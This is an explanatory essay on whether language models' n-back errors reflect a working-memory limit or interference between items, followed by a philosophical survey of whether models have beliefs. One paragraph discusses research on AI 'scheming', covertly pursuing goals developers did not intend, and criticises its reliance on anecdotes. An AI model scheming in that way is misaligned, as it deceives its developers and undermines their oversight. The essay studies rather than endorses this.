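| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | none | no match |
| 2 | k | none | no match |
| 3 | t | f | no match |
| 4 | k | k | match |
| 5 | d | t | no match |
| 6 | t | k | no match |

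When the second "t" appears, the first is a lure, because it is the same letter at the wrong distance. Someone who remembers a recent "t" but not its exact position may wrongly answer "match".

People doing the task must remember the last few letters in order and drop the oldest each time a new one appears. In four experiments, described in an abstract reproduced in *Sample records for working memory interference*, Arnaud Szmalec and colleagues found that this constant updating prevents people from binding the items strongly. A letter that is only loosely tied to its place in the sequence is easy to mistake for a match.

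### Measuring sensitivity

In most of the experiments described here, a third of the letters are matches. A player who ignores the letters and answers "match" at random 10% of the time will still be right on 63% of them. Psychologists therefore prefer a measure called d′, or sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real matches that the player calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that the player calls matches. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(80%) is +0.84 because 80% of the area under the curve lies below that point, and z(20%) is −0.84.

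A player with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Cutting the false alarms to 10% raises d′ to about 2.12. The random player has 10% hits and 10% false alarms, so their d′ is 0.

### A capacity of three

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave the task to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used 50 sequences of 24 letters for each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and showed the model one letter at a time. They defined a model's capacity as the n at which its d′ falls to about 1. GPT-3.5's d′ fell to this level at 3-back, where people's performance also usually drops sharply. They concluded that the model has a capacity limit "strikingly similar to that of humans".

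Capacity defined this way is an intervening variable, and a different threshold would have given a different number. 3-back was also the hardest version the researchers tried. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it on harder versions because of the cost.

One of Gong and colleagues' own results fits poorly with a store that has room for three items. In a spatial version of the task, an X moved around a grid, and GPT-3.5 did better when the grid was larger. A store for three locations should fill up equally fast on any grid. The researchers suggested that larger grids may cause less interference between trials. An X that moves at random among nine squares often returns to one it has just left, but it rarely does so among 49.

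Results from other memory tests are also evidence against the explanation that models have a small memory store. On 3-back, the six models that de Langis and colleagues tested were right 67% to 85% of the time, compared with about 75% for people. The same models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly and scored 92% to 99% on a test that alternates checking sums with remembering numbers, where people score about 53%. The 24 letters of an n-back sequence stay in a model's context just as those digits do. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 leading models were also nearly perfect at repeating digits in order but failed badly at reversing them. The models therefore seem able to keep items but have trouble using them.

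### Doing a different task

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models were not doing the task they had been given. They used the same sequences but had each model name the earlier letter before comparing it with the current one. At the end of the sequence in the table above, a model doing 2-back should write that "t" and "k" are different. A model doing 1-back by mistake would write that "t" and "d" are different. Both would correctly answer "no match", so a test that recorded only that answer would miss the mistake.

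All eight models tested named the right letter every time on 1-back, but their results differed greatly on the harder versions. The table shows how often five of them named the right letter.

| Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

The weakest model was doing 1-back. Even after 2-back instructions and a full worked example, it assigned a higher probability to a series of 1-back answers than to the correct 2-back answers. Hu and Lewis also tried to teach it as an experimenter would teach a person, with short practice sequences and corrections. In ten attempts it never got two in a row right. If a person did this, a psychologist would say they had misunderstood the instructions.

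Gemma 2 27B usually began with the right task, but about halfway through a 2-back sequence its 1-back answers became more common than its 2-back ones. Its own mistakes may have acted as misleading examples. To test this, Hu and Lewis replaced the model's first answers with 1-back answers. The more answers they replaced, the more 1-back answers the model gave afterwards. GPT-3.5 belongs to the same middle group, so its supposed capacity of three may partly reflect a tendency to drift into an easier task.

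Misunderstanding the task explains only some of the errors, and Hu and Lewis don't claim more than that. Llama 3.1 70B gave the highest probability to answers that fitted the assigned task from 1-back to 9-back, but its retrieval got steadily worse as n increased. On 10-back it named the right letter 57% of the time, which rose to 72% when the prompt also contained worked examples of every level from 1-back upwards.

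Even the weakest models improved greatly when they had to list the most recent letters before each answer. Hu and Lewis treat this as a different test because people have no time to recite the letters before the next one appears.

### Imprecise attention

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that attention heads cannot put enough of their weight on the right position. Suppose the target, the letter n places back, has a score of 3 and its two neighbours each have a score of 2. Softmax gives the target a weight of 0.58 and each neighbour 0.21, so much of what the head collects comes from the wrong letters. If one of the neighbours is a lure, the model may answer "match".

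They trained very small transformers on the task from scratch, each with a single layer, a single attention head and no feed-forward network. At the start of training, the head spread its attention almost evenly. As it gradually shifted its weight to the position n places back, accuracy rose. When n was larger, the trained models' attention was more spread out and their accuracy was lower.

These results are only correlations. Most of the slightly larger transformers in the same study, with two layers or several heads, were more than 95% accurate at every level from 1-back to 3-back. Gong and Zhang warn against comparing such simple networks directly with pretrained language models.

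Hu and Lewis's measurements in large models only partly fit the explanation. In Qwen 2 72B, one head put 72% of its attention on the correct letter on average. In Llama 3.1 70B, which performed better, no head put more than 9% there. A model can evidently do well on the task without any head that concentrates on the correct letter.

### Interference between letters

Even if an attention head finds the right letter, information about other letters may be mixed in at that position and affect the answer. Attending to the position more precisely would not remove that information.

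*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that items in memory interfere with one another in language models, as they do in people. A two-layer transformer trained on working-memory tasks could solve them perfectly, but a wide range of pretrained models could not. The pretrained models' errors were biased towards recent items, as people's errors are. Their representations of several items overlapped, and their performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

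Attention that spreads to neighbouring positions would also produce a bias towards recent items. Measuring attention across all trials cannot rule this out, because a head may attend to the target on average but not on the trials the model gets wrong.

### Testing precision against interference

Dongyu Gong, an author of both the capacity study and the study of small transformers, has since tested the last two explanations against each other. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence with the earlier answers already filled in correctly, so a model could not be misled by its own mistakes. The answers also fitted a different n better than the correct n in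 only 14 of 90 cases, all of them in small models at 4-back or above.

The median d′ fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back and 0.52 on 6-back. Most false alarms involved lures. On 2-back, the typical model answered "match" to 79% of lures one place away from the target but only 4% of other non-matches.

To find the most important heads, Gong used activation patching between pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter. In most models, one head had a much larger effect than the others. Gong then checked whether the five most important heads gave the target's line in the prompt at least as much attention as the lines just before and after it.

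The critical trials are misses, where a model fails to report a real match. If imprecise attention causes them, the attention heads should be attending to something other than the target. In the typical model, they did so on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On the other misses, the heads attended to the target, but either their output already favored the wrong answer, or it favored the right one and later layers did not preserve it.

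Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an important exception to these medians. In this model, the heads gave more attention to a neighbouring line on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so these five may be a poor guide to what the whole model does. If so, its misses would not count against interference, but they are not evidence for it either.

In every family, false alarms to lures look different. On 91% to 96% of them, a line next to the target, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target did, as the precision explanation predicts. Gong replies that the heads attend to the earlier occurrence of the current letter rather than to a position, so they attend to the target on a match and to the lure on a lure trial. Supporting this reply, the heads favoured the target on only about a quarter of the non-matches that the models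 answered correctly. Attention away from the target is therefore normal when there is no match, although the most useful comparison would be with lures that the models correctly rejected.

A model could still reject a lure if it used information about how far back the letter was. Gong trained linear probes to distinguish matches from lures using the running vector at the current letter. Given a random match and a random lure, the typical probe scored the match higher almost every time on 2-back and 98% of the time on 3-back, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own preference for "match" was stronger for the match only 63% of the time on 2-back and 58% on 3-back. The probes also correctly identified most of the lures that the model had called matches. They performed at chance on the vectors entering the first layer, which contain only the current letter, so the network must compute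 the information in its layers.

The main finding is that the probes' results differ from the models' answers. The models represent how far back the letter was, but that representation has little influence on what they answer.

### Changing attention and removing letters

The probes and attention measurements do not show what would improve the models' performance, so Gong changed the models' internal activity in several ways. One change sharpened attention in the three most important heads by dividing their scores by 0.67 before softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 2, this would raise the target's weight from 0.58 to 0.69.

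Another change removed some information about the distractors, meaning every earlier letter except the target. Gong averaged the models' activity for each of the 20 letters in the task to find 19 directions that encode which letter is which. Gong then halved each distractor's activity along these directions in all layers. The distractors kept their positions but became harder to identify.

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
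|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter identity | +0.60 |
| Remove activity along 19 random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity (2-back and 3-back) | −1.54 |
| Neutralise the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Neutralise ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |

Sharpening made almost no difference, and a milder version raised d′ by only 0.03. Removing the distractors' identity improved performance in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and level. At 2-back and 3-back, it reduced the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the median hit rate hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ on 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided 2-back score of 2.42. Gong also repeated a version of Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction, and found a median gain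 of 0.11.

Sharpening three heads is a weak test in the largest model, because even neutralising its ten most important heads lowered d′ by less than 0.5. Gong therefore also tried sharpening or flattening all the heads in each model at once. Sharpening was best in only two of 30 cases, and neither was in the largest model. This test also has a drawback, since it disturbs everything else the heads do.

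The gain from removing distractors could also come from blurred attention, so it does not by itself favour interference. If a head attended partly to the letters next to the target, making those letters harder to identify would help. The removal may also change where the heads attend, because the network computes keys from the same vectors. A lure that has lost half of its letter identity should receive less attention from a head that attends to that letter. Researchers could test whether this contributes to the gain by fixing the attention weights at their original values and removing the distractors' identity only from the value vectors.

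The comparison between sharpening and removal is therefore strong evidence that blurred attention is not the main problem, but weaker evidence that the heads always attend to the right item. On lure trials, they often attend to the right letter in the wrong position, and the rest of the network does not correct for this.

### Why sharpening helps so little

Gong explains the difference between the two interventions with a simple mathematical model. In slightly different notation, it is:

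d′ = (S + B) / √(V₁ + V₂)

S is how far the target's letter alone would separate matches from non-matches. B is the average effect of the distractors on this separation, and it is negative because lures push non-matches towards "match". V₁ is the variance from the distractors' letters, and V₂ is the variance from everything else.

Removing a fraction α of the distractors' content multiplies B by (1 − α) and V₁ by (1 − α)². If S is 3, B is −1 and both variances are 1, then d′ is 2 / √2, or about 1.41. Removing half of the distractors' content raises d′ to 2.5 / √1.25, or about 2.24, because the average separation grows and the variance shrinks.

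Sharpening a head's attention can only reduce the distractor content that this head adds. If the head already gives the target's line 90% of its weight, sharpening can only reduce what comes through the other 10%, and other heads may bring in much more. The formula also predicts that removing all of the distractors' content works best, giving a d′ of 3 in the example. In the experiments, complete removal gave a median gain of 0.46, somewhat less than removing half, and the formula does not explain why.

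### Transformers with one layer

The precision explanation came from single-layer transformers, and Gong found that these do have a limit that deeper networks can avoid. Their output is a weighted average of letter vectors, and if the weights are fixed, that average cannot show whether two letters are the same. For example, if an alphabet has two letters with values of 1 and −1, two identical letters average 1 or −1 and two different letters average 0, so no single cut-off separates identical pairs from different ones.

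A one-layer model can therefore detect a match only by changing where it attends when the letters are the same. Gong confirmed this by forcing trained models to split their attention between the current letter and the target in fixed proportions. The models still located the target perfectly, but their d′ fell to almost 0.

Even in these models, blurred attention does not fully explain the decline. If it did, the difference in score between the target's position and its neighbours should shrink as n grows, and models with a larger difference should make fewer false alarms to lures. Gong found neither pattern in 300 trained models.

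A two-layer transformer can first copy the letter from n places back into the current position and then compare the two letters. Two-layer models trained on the task had a d′ between 4.5 and 7.8 at every level from 1-back to 6-back, as long as their position encoding could single out a particular distance. The 15 pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough for this solution, but they do not seem to use it well, possibly because the exact distance between two occurrences of a letter seldom matters in ordinary text.

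This makes it unlikely that the models' poor scores reflect "a fundamental constraint that emerged from the architecture of the model", as Gong and colleagues suggested in 2023. The decline is also not unique to transformers. When Gong trained a selective state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network, on the same task, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as n increased.

All of these results come from tasks that used letters, and the experiments inside pretrained models used prompts with the earlier answers filled in. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model Gong tested has 14 billion weights. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) includes an n-back task for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but outside researchers cannot repeat Gong's interventions on those models because their weights are not public.

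### Is it a working-memory limit?

The five questions about constructs help separate what these studies have established from what the term "working-memory limit" may suggest. Other behavioural tests are not a good independent measure of the limit, since n-back and digit-span scores were almost unrelated in Hou and colleagues' study.

Wang and Sun tested interference in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion weights and inferred a single limited resource. But *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.21) between models' resistance to interference from newer information and their resistance to interference from older information. Model size accounted for 49% of the variation in the first and 6% in the second. If one capacity limited both, they should be more closely related.

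Gong's measurements inside the models are more useful because they do not depend on the answers they are meant to explain. The interference explanation also made a successful new prediction, that removing the distractors' identity would reduce false alarms without affecting hits. An overly small store alone would not explain so many false alarms to lures, because a model that had lost the earlier "t" would have no basis for labeling the current "t" a match.

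The errors also come from a fairly specific internal state, the activity that encodes the distractors' letters. Changing this activity affects performance far more than changing random activity of the same size. Gong did not test whether the same interference causes errors when models remember words or follow a long document. The evidence is good that these models have a real bottleneck in retrieving and using letters in this task, but it does not establish a general limit on their memory.

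Whether to call this bottleneck a limit of working memory depends on which theory of working memory one accepts. Some psychologists hold that people make errors because several items remain available and compete when a person tries to use one of them. The models' errors closely resemble errors of this kind. The evidence about people is mainly behavioural, however, and Gong points out that behaviour cannot show whether a person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. People can also forget a letter completely, while a model has every letter in its context until the end of the sequence.

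Gong improved the models' performance on this task by removing information about other letters, without increasing their storage capacity. It would therefore be wrong to say that the models fail at 3-back because their working memory is full. A researcher can reasonably say that they have a working-memory limit if this means that similar items interfere when the model uses one of them.

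## Literal, useful fiction or metaphor: positions on mental terms for networks

Researchers can agree about what causes a model's errors on the n-back task and still disagree about whether to call that cause a limit of working memory. Philosophers have similar disagreements about many other mental words, and most of their debate concerns belief. The claim that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France might be literally true, a fiction that helps people predict what the chatbot will write, or a metaphor that misleads them.

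### "It only predicts tokens"

In *Talking about Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2022, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued for caution in applying mental terms to these models. When a model completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", he argued, it may in some sense know which word is likely to come next, but this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone who has learned a foreign song by ear can also supply the next word without knowing what the song is about.

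He thought it made more sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but he still answered no for a simple chatbot, because it cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. A program that only continues text has nothing to check its words against, whereas a traveller who is unsure where Burundi is can look at a map or a road sign.

People often shorten this argument to "it only predicts tokens". The phrase accurately describes a network's output but doesn't explain how the network produces it, just as the moves a postal chess player sends her opponent don't show how she chose them. The phrase is also true of pretraining, though developers then train models further for other purposes. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is correct but doesn't explain the river's course. Whether the phrase refers to output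 or to pretraining, it doesn't rule out inner states that function in some ways like beliefs.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows that a network trained to predict can also have inner organisation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could read from its vectors whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In later work that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers changed the network's internal record of a square, and its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network therefore predicts moves at least partly by keeping track of the board.

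Further research suggests that the network trained on Othello moves tracks the board with a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. Training on prediction can therefore produce an inner model of a subject, but researchers must test how good that model is in each case. Othello is also a small, closed world, and philosophers still dispute whether language models have a comparable model of the real world.

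Shanahan's point about checking does not depend on what is inside the network. Millière and Buckner report the reply that developers reward factual accuracy in later training, which may give some inner states the function of tracking the world. Many current chatbots can also search the web, so they are no longer the simple systems Shanahan had in mind.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. On this view, the word "Burundi" in a model's output means nothing, although a reader can still learn geography from the output. The premise that models lack these intentions assumes much of what is in dispute.

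Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's text might have meaning even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a letter is meaningful because a person wrote the original, and a model's text might similarly inherit meaning from its training text. This explanation works less well when a model introduces a new name, for example for part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters. No earlier author used the name for that part, so it is hard to see where the name's meaning comes from unless the model intended it.

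*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had coined a compound word, but she may have named the water and then the bird. When Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teacher had just made. Summerfield and colleagues worry that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, attributes human traits too readily and lacks a clear theory.

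This history is a good reason for stricter experiments, but a weaker reason to avoid mental words altogether. Terrace's films undermined the claim that Nim used grammar, although they did not show that he didn't want the food he was signing for.

### Useful fictions

Someone who doubts that chatbots have beliefs may still find it convenient to say that a chatbot "thinks" the museum is open today. Fictionalists regard such statements as a useful pretence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies this idea to what chatbots write, noting that it may sometimes be better to trust a chatbot than another person. Pretence can convey real information. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, children play a game in which tree stumps count as bears. "There are two bears by the stream" is literally false, but the other players can learn from it where to find two stumps.

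When a mental term helps researchers correctly predict new behaviour, however, it starts to look like more than a useful fiction. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten open-weight models were trained only on short reactions written as if by a person with a particular core belief, such as being incapable or worthless. The models' answers to a questionnaire developed by clinicians then shifted towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The researchers had predicted this from a theory of human cognition before they ran the test.

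A fictionalist can reply that fictional characters are predictable too. Readers who know Sherlock Holmes can guess how he would behave in a new story. Anthropic's persona selection model similarly describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits do much to determine how the chatbot behaves. If so, the training may have taught the models to play an insecure character without making them believe anything about themselves.

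This is a good reply, but Holmes stays consistent because an author remembers what he is like. If a chatbot's character has no such author, something in the network must keep its traits consistent, and whatever does this is a real cause of the chatbot's answers. "The chatbot believes it is incapable" might then be false even though the network has a state that makes it answer as an insecure person would. A fictionalist who makes no claim about such a state is treating belief as an intervening variable.

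### Interpretationism and behaviourism

Interpretationists think that attributing beliefs to a chatbot can be literally true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. By this definition, roughly, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if people can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

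The view has some initial appeal because we attribute beliefs to one another in much this way. We can conclude that a colleague thinks the meeting is at ten without examining her brain. The view also offers Lederman and Mahowald a solution to the problem of new names. On this view, a model intends a name to refer to part of its drawing if that intention best explains its behaviour.

Interpretationism, like behaviourism, makes belief depend on behaviour without requiring a particular inner state. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together and ask whether the whole set makes the system's behaviour rational, whereas logical behaviourists tried to translate mental statements into statements about behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some dispositional theories of belief also define belief and desire together, which brings them close to interpretationism.

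Interpretationists explain behaviour with mental states, unlike Skinner, who wanted to explain it without giving them a special role. They would say that a woman left at half past one because she believed her appointment was at two and wanted to be on time. If somebody tells her it has moved to three, interpretationists can predict that she will leave later, without knowing which of her past actions were rewarded.

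Block's imaginary machine is a problem for both views. An interpretationist can either accept that the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs or add a condition about how a believer produces its behaviour. Adding the condition means giving up the idea that prediction is enough for belief.

Another worry is that the view attributes beliefs to too many things. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that it allows very simple creatures to have them. One could even predict a thermostat's behaviour by assuming it wants the room to be 20°C and believes it is colder. Interpretationists can reply that this assumption adds nothing to the rule "switch the heating on below 20°C". On a stricter version of the view, a system has beliefs only if attributing them predicts its behaviour better or more simply than such a rule does. Dennett's argument about gliders in the Game of Life supports this version.

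### Beliefs that change with the prompt

A chatbot may recommend a medical test when asked one way and advise against it when asked another. If its answers depend heavily on the wording, we cannot predict them well by assuming it has a single belief about the test. But people's answers also vary with wording, so some inconsistency does not show that a system has no beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of a model's behaviour a single belief could predict. They used 500 cases for each of three problems: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how probable something was and others requiring a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

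Several prompts posed the same decision in different words. One offered a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise, so someone who wants the most points should accept it when the probability that the player is the werewolf is above one third. Another told the model to act above that threshold. A third said that wrongly clearing a werewolf is twice as bad as wrongly accusing an innocent player.

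The researchers then assumed that a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For decisions with a stated threshold, one version of their model is:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. α is a general tendency to act or not, and β measures how closely the model follows the threshold. Suppose α is 0, the threshold is 20% and the model's degree of belief is 30%. The model will then act 63% of the time if β is 1 and 94% of the time if β is 5.

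For the strongest models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. When two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for decisions in a new format and in an area the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

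The result makes "belief" a useful intervening variable for strong models, at least for questions of this kind, but it does not show that belief is the right name for whatever produces the answers. A medical formula that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would give perfectly consistent answers about screening, yet few people would say that it believes anything. An interpretationist can reply that the formula cannot also play Werewolf or judge an experiment. This flexibility makes it more plausible to compare language models with believers, but Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

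Smolin and Wilder's work also partly answers an objection by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that a model's confidence can't be measured reliably. If a researcher asks the model for a percentage, the answer depends partly on random token choices. If the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers, the result depends on how much randomness the user has allowed. The probability of the token "yes" is not obviously the model's confidence that something is true. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy measurement and combine several. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as using all the other answers.

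Changes between conversations also make it unclear whether a belief belongs to the model, whose weights are the same in every conversation, or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two instances of a model can therefore disagree, much as two doctors with the same training might.

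Attributing beliefs to instances could become a way to explain away any inconsistency as a disagreement between two believers. The beliefs would then be an explanatory fiction in Skinner's sense. To avoid this, an interpretationist has to show that answers from the same instance predict one another better than answers from different instances do. Smolin and Wilder found that they generally do.

### Two literal accounts

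Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models literally have beliefs and intentions. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the argument starts from our everyday ability to recognise what others are doing. If a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of Peru and it writes "Lima", the user will say that it answered the question. Cappelen and Dever take this literally and hold that answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions. On their view, if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

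However, people also say that a calculator gave the wrong answer, and few conclude that it had a false belief. We learned to use "answer" among people, whose answers normally express beliefs, but a machine may give answers without having beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can reply that everyday judgements provide only an initial justification, which critics can defeat with evidence. But Block's machine shows that this evidence could be about how a system produces its answers. Their argument therefore gives critics more to prove, but it does not make the inner process irrelevant.

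Goldstein and Levinstein use a different argument and reach a more cautious conclusion. They think beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from existing theories: inner states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have acquired their role through something like evolution. They argue that language models meet all five and that training counts as the selection process. As an example of mirrored structure, they cite research on how models represent colours and directions.

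Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Many philosophers avoid this problem by saying that evolution gave the state the function of detecting flies, so responding to a bee is an error.

Researchers can look for similar errors in a language model. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a probe detects an internal state that marks the subject as plural. If changing that state to singular makes the model write "is", the mistake probably came from a false representation of the subject. This explains the error by what the state represents, as well as by its effect on the answer.

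Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that chatbots have dispositions to act. A person who wants to stay dry and believes it will rain tends to take an umbrella, however others word their remarks about the weather, but a chatbot's outputs may not be stable enough to explain as attempts to reach a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder's results reduce the doubt that strong models have stable beliefs, but they are weaker evidence about desires, because the prompts often specified which outcomes to value.

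### When the inner process decides

Alex Grzankowski argued in 2024 that researchers cannot establish intelligence from behaviour alone. He was criticising a study in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 after giving it a wide range of tasks. According to Block's argument, such tests don't show how a system produces its answers. Grzankowski therefore recommends studying the algorithms and representations inside the network.

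Millière and Buckner note that language models produce new text and have a limited capacity for memorising, so a defender of the Microsoft study can reply that GPT-4 is not Block's machine. But a model might still rely on shortcuts that work only for familiar problems. Friedman and Duede would stress that careful behavioural tests can detect many of these shortcuts. Grzankowski's argument is therefore strongest against studies that treat impressive performance as sufficient.

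Beckmann and Queloz ask what kind of processing would count as understanding. They regard understanding as a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | Several ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Concepts, by means of facts | Michael Jordan and basketball |
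| Principled | Many facts, by means of a rule | Sums and a method for adding |

Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for principled understanding includes "grokking", a sudden change that sometimes occurs late in training. Researchers might train a small network to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. For a long time, the network correctly answers only the sums in its training data. It then starts to solve new ones, and its internal organisation typically becomes simpler. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that it has replaced memorised answers with a compact procedure.

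It could be misleading to say that models understand, because they also use crude shortcuts, sometimes alongside these procedures. Beckmann and Queloz agree that models use shortcuts, and think researchers should find out which mechanism handles a particular task, and how sophisticated it is, before saying that a model understands that task. People also understand some sums and recite others, but Beckmann and Queloz think language models differ from people in running many different mechanisms in parallel. Their approach makes claims of understanding easier to test, but it depends on accepting that understanding is mainly a matter of making such connections.

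In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies a similar idea to knowledge. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour may fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that they have slit-shaped pupils. That fit does not show that the network uses either rule. At the other extreme, a traditional program may contain an explicit rule that a programmer can read.

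Between these, Budding places tacit knowledge, an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no explicit statement of the rule but has an inner structure that corresponds to the rule and guides behaviour. Davies's main requirement is roughly that cases covered by the same rule have a common inner cause. He doubted that neural networks could meet it, but Budding argues that language models can.

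Her main example is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This suggests that one structure influences several answers about where the tower is, as tacit knowledge requires. A simple link between "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" would not explain why the directions changed too.

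The edit could also have added a strong new signal that overrode the original fact without replacing it. To rule this out, researchers could remove the original information and check that the network then fails on questions about the tower's location but not on those about other buildings. Budding describes the evidence as preliminary. Tacit knowledge is a hypothetical construct in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, whereas saying that a system conforms to a rule only summarises its behaviour.

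### Kelly's search for a middle level

Kelly criticizes all the usual ways of describing a language model. A statistical description explains the training but not the structures it produces. Research on circuits explains particular structures, such as a group of 26 attention heads that helps GPT-2 small identify who receives something in a sentence. But these findings together do not explain the whole model. Descriptions in terms of reasoning and understanding cover the whole system, but they do not show which mechanisms produce its abilities or why those abilities sometimes disappear when a question changes slightly.

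Kelly instead calls language models systems of "representational compression". They preserve patterns that recur throughout their training text but lose the connection between a particular statement and its evidence. A model can therefore write a reference with a plausible author, year and journal to an article that does not exist. Kelly concludes that a model's text can have the form of a reasoned claim without the basis in evidence that a researcher's claim should have.

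This describes one important weakness well, but "compression" is a very general term. It does not predict, for example, that a model will confuse a letter three places back with one two places back. Kelly presents his proposal as a specification for a future theory, so the omission may be reasonable. But explaining one ability at a time does not make circuit research a failure. Psychologists have learned a great deal about memory without a theory of the whole mind, and a claim about a model's memory may not need a theory of the whole model either.

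### Different answers for different terms

Someone can accept one mental term for language models and reject another. David Chalmers's approach to belief allows for this. He proposes that researchers look for "generalised" attitudes, which share some but not all features of human belief.

An attention head "attends" in the technical sense if it weights some positions more than others, regardless of which theory of belief or rationality is correct. Psychologists use "attention" to describe the whole system, so applying their sense of the word to a chatbot requires evidence about its behaviour as well as its attention heads.

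"Memory" requires that a system retain information and use it later, which language models do in several ways. A "working-memory limit" also requires, among other things, that errors have a particular cause. Interpretationism is little help in explaining such errors because it predicts what a system will do by assuming that it is rational, whereas psychologists mostly use limited memory to explain why people do worse than a rational person with perfect memory would. Even if a model that calls a lure a match wants to answer correctly and believes that it has, this does not explain the mistake. An explanation requires a functional or mechanistic account of how the model retrieves and compares letters.

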